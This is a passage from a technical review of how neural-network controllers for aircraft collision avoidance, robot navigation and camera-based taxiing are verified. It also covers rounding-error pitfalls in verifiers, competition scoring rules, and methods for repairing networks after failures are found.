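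In one confirmed failure, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more. The network then issues an advisory to descend at that rate, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. A late reversal is dangerous because the ownship loses time cancelling its climb. Suppose it is climbing at exactly 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s, and reverses with a third of gravity, the minimum acceleration in the model. It reaches the required descent rate after 4.7 seconds, when it is back at its starting altitude. After six seconds it is only 33 ft below that altitude, but if it had kept climbing it would have been 150 ft above it. Five of the six published failures with a level intruder involve a reversal. In the sixth, the network repeats the previous advisory.

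The two "safe" results hold only when the intruder flies level. When the team let it climb or descend, they found failures in those two networks too.

It is unclear how many of the failures arise from compression, because the networks may have copied some errors from the VerticalCAS table. Jeannin and colleagues had shown that the original proposal for ACAS X was unsafe in some states, and Teuber and colleagues did not compare the networks with the table.

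The search also covers every state in which an NMAC is still avoidable, whether or not the network's own earlier advisories could lead there. This may partly explain why Julian and Kochenderfer had been able to prove vertical networks safe by forward reachability. They also assumed bounds on how the aircraft move, and they found potentially unsafe encounters when they relaxed those bounds.

### Robots that collide or turn forever

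The Turtlebot is a small wheeled robot with seven laser distance sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer it to a target without a map. Each network has two layers of 16 ReLUs. It receives the seven sensor readings, plus the direction and distance to the target, and chooses whether to move forward, turn left or turn right.

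The team trained the networks directly, with three reinforcement learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO). They kept 780 networks, 260 per algorithm, all with a success rate of at least 96% in training. Because the team had no earlier policy to compare the networks with, they relied on common-sense requirements. The robot must not move forward if an obstacle blocks the way ahead and there is room to turn, and it must not turn on the spot forever.

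The second requirement involves several decisions in a row, which is difficult to check without a map because the program can't predict what the sensors will measure next. The team solved this by making each turn exactly 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring sensors. After a right turn, each distance moves to the next sensor on the left, and only the rightmost reading is new. If the robot turns right and then left, all its readings are the same as before. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so the robot repeats these two turns forever. A full circle takes twelve turns, so the query needs twelve runs of the network.

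The verification tool Marabou gave these results:

| Training algorithm | Networks that can collide | Networks that can alternate forever | Full-circle checks violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

The last column counts only the checks that finished. About 29% of the full-circle checks reached the 12-hour limit. Only two of the 780 networks passed the team's selection on all six properties (three kinds of collision and three kinds of loop). One of these was so conservative that it needed twice as much free space ahead as the other to move forward.

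These results are compatible with the high success rates, because the search only has to find one combination of sensor readings that leads to a wrong action. In one simulated example, the robot keeps alternating between left and right turns. Adding an obstacle 30 degrees to its left changes one input, and the robot then drives to the target. Amir and colleagues also reproduced failures on a physical robot, so these failures are not just artefacts of the simulator.

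A faster search that follows the network's gradient towards a violation found 1,421 of the 2,126 violated collision checks and missed the other third. More training did not reliably remove failures. The team saved five versions of each network during training and found 21 cases with DDQN, ten with Reinforce and one with PPO in which a later version could circle forever although an earlier one could not.

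The collision checks cover only one decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that such checks cannot account for a policy's long-term effects. This matters less for the Turtlebot than for an aircraft, because a single step forward into an obstacle is already a collision. But the checks also include every combination of readings that fits the description, even some that the robot may never meet on its way to a target.

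### Taxiing by camera

TaxiNet is a network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A short handwritten formula converts these estimates into a steering command. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

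The network learned directly from images instead of compressing an older policy, so engineers have no older policy to compare it with. They can still measure the error in each position estimate, because the simulator provides the aircraft's true position for every image it renders. However, a small error does not show that the aircraft will stay on the runway.

Conventional verification is difficult here because the input is an image. Even a small image of 128 pixels gives the network 128 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) therefore replaces the camera with a second network that turns the aircraft's position and heading into a plausible image. The combined network has only a few inputs, which existing tools can handle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based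 Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) extends the method to several control steps at once, but each step adds two inputs to represent variation in the images.

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), Chakraborty and Bansal obtain an image for each state directly from a photorealistic simulator. They combine the network's responses to these images with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which calculates how close to failure the system will get from each state and marks the states from which it will fail.

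*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses the approach to map the starting positions from which the aircraft leaves the runway on clear mornings, evenings and nights, and on an overcast morning. In all conditions, the aircraft fails if it starts too close to the runway's edge. Some of these failures would happen with any controller. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, an aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 11 degrees outwards crosses it in half a second.

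*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) combines the stress testing of the previous section with verification tools to find the most likely series of image disturbances that leads to a failure. The failures it found needed less unusual disturbances than the failures found by simpler search methods.

### How large an error the taxiing aircraft can tolerate

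Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, leave the network out of the calculation and ask how large its errors may become. The aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and turns at the rate

u = tan(−0.013 × estimated distance − 0.44 × estimated angle)

with distances in metres and angles in radians. The formula shows how an error in the estimate moves the aircraft. If the network always overestimates the angle by e, the aircraft stops turning only when it is about 34e metres to one side of the centreline. A constant error of 2.6 degrees is therefore enough to exceed Boeing's limit of 1.5 m, and one of 17 degrees would take the aircraft to the edge of the runway, 10 m from the centreline.

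The team measured the network's errors on simulated images and set limits that contained a chosen share of those errors. They then assumed that the network made the most harmful error within these limits at every moment. The aircraft stayed on the runway for the full 20 seconds when the limits contained 99.68% of the observed errors, but it could leave the runway when they contained 99.7%.

The method produces the exact sequence of errors that causes this failure, but nobody has shown that the network would make those errors in that order on real images. The result therefore shows that the steering formula fails under assumed errors, which is weaker evidence against the network than a crash in the simulator. The proof, on the other hand, leaves out some errors that do occur, since about three in a thousand observed errors lie outside the limits for which it holds.

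Lin and colleagues also studied a network that does imitate a known controller, one that plans ahead by optimisation. The network steers a rover past obstacles in the dark, where the rover's estimate of its own position gets worse every second. The original controller can hit an obstacle from some starting states, and the method returned the paths that lead to these collisions. The set of possibly unsafe states was larger for the network. The team attributes this partly to imitation errors and partly to loose bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN, so the extra states are not confirmed failures. Simulation missed many of the original controller's unsafe states, even with 10,000 runs from each state. As with the airship, the random errors in these runs seldom all pushed in the same direction.

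### Which causes recur

A jump in an input angle has been a likely cause of failures only in ACAS Xu, where the angle jumps when the intruder passes behind the ownship. The Turtlebot networks also receive an angle, the direction to the target, but Amir and colleagues attribute no failure to a jump in it. The cruise control network takes no angle as input, so it cannot have this fault.

Switching between networks is likewise a suspected cause of failure only in ACAS Xu. In the encounter with the long right turn, the weak turn begins just as the falling tau selects a new network. In Bak and Tran's record, the strong turn also begins with a switch, to the network for a tau of 5 seconds. The timing alone does not show that the switches caused the turns. Showing that would require running the previous network on the same inputs and getting a different advisory. The vertical collision avoidance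 system also switches between networks, but there a single wrong advisory from one network is enough to violate the envelope. The robot, the car and the taxiing aircraft each use only one network.

Failures near the edge of a range are more common. In ACAS Xu, most failures in random simulation involve an ownship close to its minimum speed. The taxiing aircraft fails near the edge of the runway, and the car's crash begins close to the point where braking would come too late. But none of these studies shows that the network is less accurate there because its training data end nearby. A simpler explanation is that these states leave little room for error. For example, a slow aircraft moves a shorter distance sideways than a fast one in a turn of the same duration.

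A shortage of training data is a plausible cause mainly in the directly trained controllers. The airship rarely met the dangerous sequences of gusts in training, and a robot that usually reaches its target has little experience of the situations in which it would get stuck. TaxiNet's variation with daylight and cloud is consistent with gaps in the training images, but does not prove them. The explanation is much weaker for ACAS Xu, because the designers could train the networks on every point of the table's grid. Those networks' errors have more to do with how closely a small network can fit the table and how it behaves between grid points.

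## How far a proof or a counterexample can be trusted

A verification result can be wrong about the network if the verification program has a bug or calculates differently from the computer that runs the network. Even a result that is right about the network can be wrong about the aircraft if the model of the encounter leaves something out.

Mistakes about the network mostly affect proofs, because anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but a "safe" result covers far too many inputs to test one by one.

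### Rounding errors

Most verification programs treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers actually use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in the common 64-bit format). The order of a calculation can therefore change its result. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example. Working from left to right, a computer finds that

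10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2,020 = 2,020

10²⁰ + 2,020 − 10²⁰ = 0

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 16,384 apart, so adding 2,020 changes nothing.

The team built a small network around this effect. One of its units adds a huge number ω, then −ω, then 1, which gives 1. A verifier that adds the 1 earlier loses it to rounding and gets 0. It then overlooks half of the input range, where the network gives a different answer. The team tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program. They tried three such programs and 8,500 combinations of settings, and MIPVerify missed the existing violation every time.

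An inspector would easily notice such a large weight, so the team also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers, whose weights multiply to give ω. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the smallest value they tested, the average weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. All three versions of MIPVerify still missed the violation in more than nine out of ten of these networks, and in all the networks with a larger ω.

They then hid the unit in a network that recognises handwritten digits. The altered network adds one to the original network's answer if the image's top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. MIPVerify reported that small changes to the image could cause an error for 4.38% of the test images, exactly as for the unaltered network, but the correct figure was 100%.

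In preliminary tests of other tools, ReluVal found the violation in the small network. But nnenum wrongly reported 180 of 980 digit images as safe and left the other 800 undecided. Teuber and colleagues used nnenum for their two "safe" results on vertical collision avoidance. Nobody designed the collision-avoidance networks to make a verifier give wrong answers, so these tests don't show that the two results are wrong.

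Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence against their attack, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This did not affect the digit network's accuracy, but it stops the two huge numbers from cancelling exactly. In about half of the altered networks, the change permanently switches off the hidden unit. In the other half the unit still works, but the verifier can usually detect it. In one such digit network, MIPVerify detected the problem for 98.3% of the images.

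### Ordinary networks with chosen inputs

A proof can fail even when nobody has tampered with the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained image classifiers in a standard way and looked for inputs on which MIPVerify was wrong.

1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just reported that no permitted change could alter its classification.
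2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it.
3. They shifted small patches of pixels at random by up to two ten-millionths until the rounding errors tipped the classification over.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five methods of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest method on graphics processors also had the largest rounding errors, and they found such inputs in 32 of its 64 cases, compared with only eight for another method on the same processor. A proof therefore applies to a network together with the software and hardware that run it.

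The rounding errors are tiny. The largest lead they overturned was 0.00032 in the classification score, so in the ACAS Xu prototype rounding is likely to matter mainly where two advisories have almost equal costs. But a "safe" result alone does not show how close the costs came to a tie.

Loose bounds can give some accidental protection. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too wide for such narrow margins. Jia and Rinard then hand-built a network that also defeated CROWN.

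They consider four remedies. A tool could verify a slightly larger region than necessary, but this gives no guarantee. It could calculate with exact fractions, but that would probably be slow, and the proof would hold only for a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. It could round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which gives a valid proof for one particular implementation. Engineers could also make the network round its own intermediate values so coarsely that every implementation gives the same result.

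Bak and Tran state that their backward search avoids numerical problems of this kind because it only runs the networks. That is true as long as the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs. But the search also uses linear programming to find which rounded states a set touches, and a rounding error there could in principle make it miss a state and invalidate a proof of safety. Such an error could not create a false collision, because Bak and Tran replay each failure on the original networks.

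### When tools disagree

Verification programs also contain bugs, and the annual contest has rules to expose them. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same penalty for the previous year.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the input violates the property, the "safe" answer was wrong. However, if every tool misses a counterexample, their "safe" answers count as correct.

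Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence if they share code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 contest, computes its bounds with the same library as alpha-beta-CROWN. A bug in that library could lead both tools to the same false proof.

Running a counterexample may not settle whether it is valid. Earlier contests accepted inputs that missed the conditions by a small tolerance. For example, the three-unit network from earlier has a maximum output of 0.01, so it satisfies a requirement that the output stay below 0.01005. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input x = 0.51 would count as a counterexample, because its output of 0.01 is only 0.00005 below the limit. Two tools could then give opposite answers and both be right under the rules.

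For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the check on counterexamples. The input must now meet its conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers can't use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

A false counterexample is easier to detect than a false "safe" result. Agate's developers report that a last-minute bug made the tool return invalid counterexamples, which anyone could discover by running the network on them. SobolBox returns "safe" when its search for the highest and lowest outputs finds no violation, and its developer calls these answers unsound. Running the network on more inputs might expose a false "safe" result, but it can't confirm a true one.

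Another way to catch false proofs is to include checks with known violations, because any "safe" answer to them must be wrong. In one set of 200 image checks, about 18% have known violations, and the designers kept these deliberately. In another set, the designers removed most such checks, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. The 2026 contest also included 60 checks from SoundnessBench, a benchmark intended to test the verifiers.

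### Proofs that another program can check

A tool can make a proof easier to trust by writing it in a form that a much simpler program can check. For a claim that the output of the three-unit network never exceeds 0.02, the proof would list the four possible combinations of active ReLUs and show that an output above 0.02 leads to a contradiction in each.

For example, if the units with thresholds 0.50 and 0.51 are active and the third is not, x is at least 0.51 and the output is 0.52 − x. The output could exceed 0.02 only if x were below 0.50, which is impossible. The checking program only has to confirm that the list covers every case and that each contradiction follows. It can do this with exact fractions, and bugs in the tool that found the proof don't matter.

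For a large network, the list of cases can become very long. The proof would also still assume exact arithmetic, so it would remove the risk from bugs in the tool but not from rounding in the aircraft's computer. Under the contest's scoring rules, a tool has to provide evidence only when it claims a violation.

### From the network to the aircraft

Even a flawless proof applies only to the encounters in its model. The following table lists five relevant assumptions that Bak and Tran made and the likely effect of dropping each one.

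| Assumption | Weakens a proof? | Weakens a counterexample? |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensors | yes | sometimes |
| Immediate and exact obedience | yes | sometimes |
| Constant speeds | yes | hardly |
| Intruder flies straight | yes | hardly |
| Distance checked once a second | yes | no |

The two columns differ because a proof has to cover every encounter, while a counterexample needs only one. Aircraft often hold their speed and course for a minute or two, so a collision with an intruder that does so remains possible even if other intruders accelerate or turn. Dropping the assumption that the intruder flies straight weakens a proof the most, because a faster intruder could then keep turning towards the ownship.

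A counterexample is less convincing if it depends on a condition that real aircraft never meet, such as error-free sensors. According to the review by Katz and colleagues, transponders report altitude in rounded steps, and estimates of the direction to another aircraft contain errors that persist over time. ACAS X therefore compares advisories across several possible states, each with a weight, but Bak and Tran gave the networks a single exact state.

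This could matter in the encounter where the ownship reverses its turn as the intruder crosses the line directly behind it. Some of the weighted states would probably lie on each side of that line. Averaging their costs might delay the reversal, bring it forward or prevent it.

The timing of the pilot's response can matter just as much. In the encounter where the system turns a slow ownship back into the intruder's path, the ownship flies at 114 ft/s. If its pilot began the turn five seconds late, the ownship would first fly another 570 ft straight ahead, more than the 500 ft that define a near mid-air collision. The networks would also receive different inputs from then on, so finding out whether the aircraft still came too close would require a new simulation.

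### Gaps in the proof of safety

Checking the distance once a second cannot produce a false collision, because the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other at the moment of the check. But Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships can miss a collision, because its aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 ft/s. At that speed, an intruder crosses the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so it can enter and leave between two checks.

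They note that enlarging the sets would extend the method to every instant. A crude way would be to count any distance below 1,700 ft at each whole-second check as unsafe, since the distance can change by at most 1,200 ft in the half second before or after it. It is unclear whether the networks would pass this stricter test.

Another gap comes from the treatment of altitude. If tau is falling, the search checks for a collision only at the moment tau reaches zero. But two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 10 ft/s stay within 100 ft of each other's altitude for 20 seconds, and the proof doesn't cover a collision later in that period. The proof for Horizontal CAS does cover later collisions, because its search continued after tau reached zero.

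### How alarming the failures are

The collisions are less alarming because the 45 networks are an early prototype, while the standardised system uses a table. Engineers had also found better ways to train such networks, so these particular collisions may not occur in a later version. But the prototype shows that a network can copy most of the table's decisions and still steer an aircraft into a collision.

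Bak and Tran also left out the adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the networks' costs during flight. Their model takes the advisory with the lowest cost directly from a network. The adjustments might have changed some of the turns.

A more important omission is the vertical advisories that the complete ACAS Xu also issues. According to the review by Katz and colleagues, the system can combine these with turns or choose between the two depending on the situation. Even at 500 ft per minute, an aircraft climbs 100 ft in 12 seconds, and the published encounters last about a minute or longer. A timely climb or descent could therefore have prevented a collision in the encounters at equal altitude. The results show that the horizontal networks fail, but not that an aircraft with the whole system would collide.

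The horizontal failures can still cause harm, because many unmanned aircraft climb and descend slowly. If an aircraft needs the vertical logic to recover from a bad turn, the turn has made the encounter more dangerous.

The speeds are another reason to doubt that the failures matter in practice. Bak and Tran searched the whole operating range, including combinations that are rare in real traffic. In three of their four published encounters, the intruder flies at 1,100 ft/s or more, which is over 650 knots. That is well above an airliner's cruising speed and, at high altitude, faster than sound.

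The remaining encounter, the one with the late reversal, is harder to dismiss because its speeds are plausible. The intruder flies at about 231 knots and the ownship at about 66, which would fit a turboprop airliner and a small unmanned aircraft. The encounter was rare in random simulations partly because the testers sampled a wide range of speeds, so it may be more or less common in real traffic.

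### Would the table have failed too?

Some of these failures may come from the score table that the networks copy. The table also penalizes unnecessary alerts, so its advice can leave a small risk of collision in some states to avoid many needless turns. A near mid-air collision in one of those states would not necessarily be a compression error.

Jeannin and colleagues showed that this is a real possibility when they found unsafe states in the original proposal for ACAS X. But they analyzed climbs and descents, so their results cannot settle whether the horizontal table would fail in the encounters that Bak and Tran found.

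The direct test would be to replay each encounter from the same starting state, using the table instead of the networks. If the table also led to a collision, retraining the networks to match it more closely would not help, and engineers would have to change the table or the model behind it. If the aircraft stayed apart, the likely cause would be the compression of the table into networks, and engineers could start by examining the first second in which the two advisories differed. Researchers outside the project may find this test difficult to run, since Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original training data.

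Compression caused at least one wrong advisory, the violation of property 8, where the network and the table disagree. It may also have caused the late reversal. Since −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, a correctly computed table should have the same costs at both. The table might still contain a reversal there for some other reason, but it should not contain one just because the intruder crosses from −180 to 180 degrees or back.

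## Changing the design after a failure is found

After finding a wrong advisory or a collision, engineers can change the network's weights, change its inputs and outputs, or change only the software around it. Researchers have tried most of these remedies on the ACAS Xu prototype or on similar networks. They usually aimed to enforce a rule about a single advisory, so most of the results do not show whether the aircraft would then stay apart.

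### Retraining on counterexamples

The most direct remedy is to resume training and penalise the network for the counterexample. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) automates this by alternating between training and verification.

The loop needs a number that measures how badly an input violates the property. For property 8, which permits only clear of conflict or weak left, it can be

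s(x) = lowest cost among the three forbidden advisories − lowest cost among the two permitted ones

The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score, so a negative s means that it follows a forbidden one. Suppose the network gives clear of conflict a score of 12, weak left 11, weak right 10.5 and both strong turns higher scores. Then s is 10.5 − 11 = −0.5, and the aircraft makes the forbidden right turn.

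1. An optimisation program searches the property's region for the input with the lowest s. The team found that the worst counterexample led to more successful repairs than the first one the program came across.
2. Training resumes with the usual loss plus a penalty of μ × max(0, −s) for each counterexample. The factor μ starts at 1 and doubles whenever the counterexample survives a round of training.
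3. The program searches again, and any new counterexamples go back into step 2.
4. Once the search finds nothing, a verifier called ERAN tries to prove the property for the whole region. If ERAN finds a counterexample that the search missed, the loop continues.

The search is much faster than a proof, and the verifier usually has to run only once.

The team compared SpecRepair with three other methods on 36 repair tasks for the prototype networks, with a limit of three hours per task. nRepair, which Dong, Sun and colleagues (2020) developed in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, adjusts the weights of the units most responsible for a violation. DL2 builds logical constraints into the training. Minimal modification uses a verifier to search for the smallest change in the weights.

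| Method | Tasks repaired | Median agreement with the original network |
|---|---|---|
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% |
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – |

The median task took SpecRepair five or ten minutes, depending on which of the paper's two tables is right.

These totals look better than they are because 33 of the 36 tasks, including all 28 that SpecRepair repaired, concern property 2, whose violation the developers later judged acceptable. The violation of property 8 is a real error, and no method repaired it. SpecRepair ran out of time, and ERAN could neither prove nor refute nRepair's result.

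Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had no access to the original training data, so they used sampled outputs of the original network instead. The 99.5% agreement score therefore measures how often the repaired network agrees with the faulty one, not with the score table.

Even the remaining 0.5% can include many side effects. The region of property 2 is only about 0.02% of the input space by volume. If the samples covered the operating range evenly, at least 24 of every 25 changed advisories lay outside the region that the repair targeted. The test does not show whether these changes moved the network closer to the table or further from it.

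One repaired network, N₂,₇, agreed with its original on only 14.5% of the samples. That figure may be a misprint, because the network's average error in the costs was 0.15, about the same as in networks that agreed on 98% or more.

nRepair has a different weakness. Its repaired networks had a median error of about 2,000 in the costs, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair, because it tries to preserve only the winning advisory. Costs this far off could lead to a wrong choice when ACAS Xu averages them over several possible states, even where each state on its own has the right winner. In their own tests, Dong and colleagues report a success rate of 98.46% on the ACAS Xu networks, at an average of 6.5 minutes per repair. Across all their networks, including image classifiers, the repaired versions matched the originals 97.51% of the time. The two teams used different repair tasks, which may explain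 part of the gap to 87.6%.

### Solving for a small weight change

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, calculate the new weights directly instead of retraining the network. Their method finds the smallest change to one layer that makes the network satisfy a property throughout a region of inputs, or proves that no change to that layer can do so.

The three-unit network from earlier shows how this works. Its output has a spike of 0.01 at x = 0.51, and the property allows at most 0.005. Let the weights of the three ReLUs be a, b and c, so that

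f(x) = a ReLU(x − 0.50) + b ReLU(x − 0.51) + c ReLU(x − 0.52)

with a = 1, b = −2 and c = 1 at the start. Between the thresholds f is a straight line, so its highest value must lie at a threshold or at an end of the range. At 0 and 0.50 the output is always 0, which leaves three conditions:

- at x = 0.51: 0.01a ≤ 0.005
- at x = 0.52: 0.02a + 0.01b ≤ 0.005
- at x = 1: 0.50a + 0.49b + 0.48c ≤ 0.005

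All three are linear in the weights, so linear programming finds the smallest change at once. It lowers a from 1 to 0.5 and leaves b and c unchanged. The property then holds for every value of x, although the program checked only a few points.

But the repair also lowers the output at x = 1 from 0 to −0.25, which the property allows because it sets no lower limit. If the engineer also requires an output of 0 at x = 0.52 and x = 1, the answer becomes a = 0.5, b = −1 and c = 0.5, which halves the spike and changes nothing outside it. This repair changes the weights by four times as much in total, so the smallest change in the weights is not always the smallest change in behaviour.

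The example alters only the last layer. Altering a weight in an earlier layer changes the slope of the output and also moves the thresholds at which later ReLUs switch on, so the conditions are no longer linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by running two copies of the network together. The original copy determines which ReLUs are active, and the altered copy calculates the output with the same ReLUs active. The thresholds stay where they were, so the problem is linear again for any single layer. However, the aircraft's computer would have to run both copies.

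### Property 8 on ten slices

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this method to the violation of property 8 in N₂,₉. Their program has to find every corner of every piece on which the network is linear, and it could do so only in two dimensions for networks of this size. They therefore chose ten random two-dimensional slices of the property's five-dimensional region, all containing violations.

The property also permits either of two advisories, but a linear program cannot express that choice. So for each corner point, they required the advisory to which the original network had given the lower cost.

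Only the last layer could be repaired in this way, and the program proved that no change to any other single layer would work. Repairing the last layer does not change the thresholds, so the result is an ordinary network of the same size. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of points from the slices.

| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
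| Violations left on the ten slices | none, by proof | 181 of the sampled points (3 before) |
| Violations left elsewhere, of 5,466 | 290 | 216 |
| Correct points that became wrong, of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |
| Time | 21.2 seconds | stopped after 78 minutes |

The provable repair did no damage at the sampled points and removed about 95% of the violations outside the slices, but the repaired network still violates property 8 at the remaining 5%. The proof covers only the ten slices, which are a negligible part of the region because they have no volume in five dimensions.

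The test for damage is also narrow. It counts a point as correct if the network complies with property 8 there, and property 8 applies only in its own region. The last layer's weights affect N₂,₉'s outputs for every input, including encounters in which the intruder is ahead, and the 5,466 points do not show how the change affected those encounters.

The method is still a large advance on minimal modification. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that it handled more than 150,000 corner points in under 30 seconds, while minimal modification took a few days to repair only three points of the same network.

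REASSURE, the tool described in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), also repairs whole regions and aims to keep the change local. Its developers compared it with Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool on a Horizontal CAS network and a rule similar to property 5. They chose Horizontal CAS because its networks have three inputs, and the other tool could not handle the five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks.

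### Changing the inputs and the advisories

Some failures seem to come from limits on the inputs the networks receive or the commands they can issue, and changing the weights may not fix those. Bak and Tran suggest, but did not test, two changes for the encounter in which the system commands an immediate right turn and the aircraft still collide.

The first suggestion is a longer range. The aircraft approach each other at about 1,170 ft/s at the start of this encounter, so each extra nautical mile would give the ownship about five more seconds. The designers would have to extend the table, retrain the networks and fit sensors that detect aircraft at the greater distance. But the extra time alone would not make the networks turn the aircraft the right way.

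The second suggestion is a "do not turn" advisory. The existing "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre, so the system cannot currently order an aircraft to hold its course. Judging by the distances calculated earlier for straight flight, the new advisory would have prevented neither the collision for which Bak and Tran propose it nor the one with the late reversal.

The advisory would have prevented the two collisions that the system itself caused, if the networks had selected it. Adding a sixth advisory would also require a new table and 54 networks instead of 45, because each combination of previous advisory and tau value has its own network.

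The late reversal calls for a different repair. Its likely cause is the jump in the angle to the intruder, which the designers could remove by giving the networks the intruder's position as two coordinates,

x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ

At the distance where the reversal began, the intruder was about 60 ft to one side of the line behind the ownship before the jump in angle and about 52 ft to the other side after it. The inputs would then change by only about 110 ft, on a scale that extends to 60,760 ft in each direction. A network could still order a reversal at that point, but the encoding would no longer create a large jump in the inputs that might cause one.

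This change keeps the number of inputs at five. The relative heading ψ would still be an angle with its own jump, and replacing it with its sine and cosine would add a sixth input, which makes verification slower. The usual properties would also need rewriting, because a limit on ρ is a simple range in the current inputs but a circle in x and y, and most tools accept only straight boundaries.

Bak and Tran point out that Horizontal CAS used coordinates of this kind in Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proof. Julian and Kochenderfer used them to simplify the analysis. The proof is weak evidence that the encoding prevents late reversals, because it covers only one pair of speeds, and Bak and Tran's rounded version of the prototype was also safe at those speeds, even though its networks receive the angle.

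### Rounding the inputs on board

Jia and Rinard propose keeping the rounding layer in the aircraft's software so that the proof covers the system that flies.

The layer rounds inputs to the table's own grid, so the network's outputs at the grid points stay the same and the network needs no retraining. The rounding added about 2% to the running time. On the grid, the smaller of the two networks gave the same advisory as the table in 96.87% of states, and the larger did so in 98.54%.

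The gain is greatest after a change of weights, because a complete check then takes so little time. At the speed that Jia and Rinard measured for the smaller network on one processor core, a program could run the networks on all 120 million states of the original ACAS Xu table in about a minute. The same run would determine whether each single-advisory property holds, including property 8, and list every state where the networks and the table disagree.

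Rounding gives the controller less precise information about the encounter. The grid has 41 directions, 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the direction to the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 56,000 ft away, that moves its apparent position by as much as 4,400 ft. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because nearest-entry table lookup has the same effect, and it gave good results in earlier simulations. They add that a designer can choose a finer grid than the table's if the check can still be done without requiring too much computation.

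The jump in the angle remains after rounding because the grid contains both −180 and 180 degrees as separate values, and the network may give different advisories for them. One extra line of code in the rounding layer could merge the two values, but the designers would have to decide which output to keep.

Bak and Tran make the same argument for whole encounters. They describe their approach as attractive for certification because a system with a rounding layer behaves like a large lookup table. Their closed-loop proof for fast ownships applies only to the grid they used, which measures positions and headings relative to the intruder's course, so Jia and Rinard's grid would need a separate proof.

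An operator would also have to fly at the speeds this proof covers, which few unmanned aircraft can reach. A restriction on the ownship's speed is enforceable because the aircraft can monitor its speed and hand over to another system when it leaves the range. But no operator can control how fast an intruder flies, so a proof that depends on the intruder's speed is much less useful.

### Keeping the table where the networks disagree with it

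If a network copies the table correctly almost everywhere, the aircraft can carry the network plus the few parts of the table that the network gets wrong. Damour and colleagues (2021) designed a hybrid controller on this principle in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They treat the table, which the ACAS Xu standards already include, as the requirement, and they consider the ten properties of the Reluplex study insufficient for certification.

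They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. For each box they collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners, and compare them with every advisory that the network can give anywhere inside. The box passes if

network's advisories in the box ⊆ table's advisories at its corners

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. If six corners of a box have clear of conflict and two have weak left, for example, the network may give either of these anywhere in the box. If it can give weak right at even a single point, the box fails.

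The check runs in two stages. A fast tool, DeepPoly, bounds the network's outputs and either proves that a box passes or is inconclusive. Two exact tools, Reluplex and Planet, then determine whether the remaining boxes pass. These boxes lie mostly where the system orders turns and the advisories' scores are close together.

During flight, a small module looks up which box the aircraft is in. If the box passed, the module uses the network's advisory, and if not, it uses the stored part of the table.

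Damour and colleagues ran the check with both aircraft at the same altitude and at constant speeds, 438 ft/s for the ownship and 414 ft/s for the intruder. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. They tested the prototype's networks and two new designs, which they trained on every entry of the table. The only aim is to reproduce the table, so the usual concern about fitting a network too closely to its training data does not apply.

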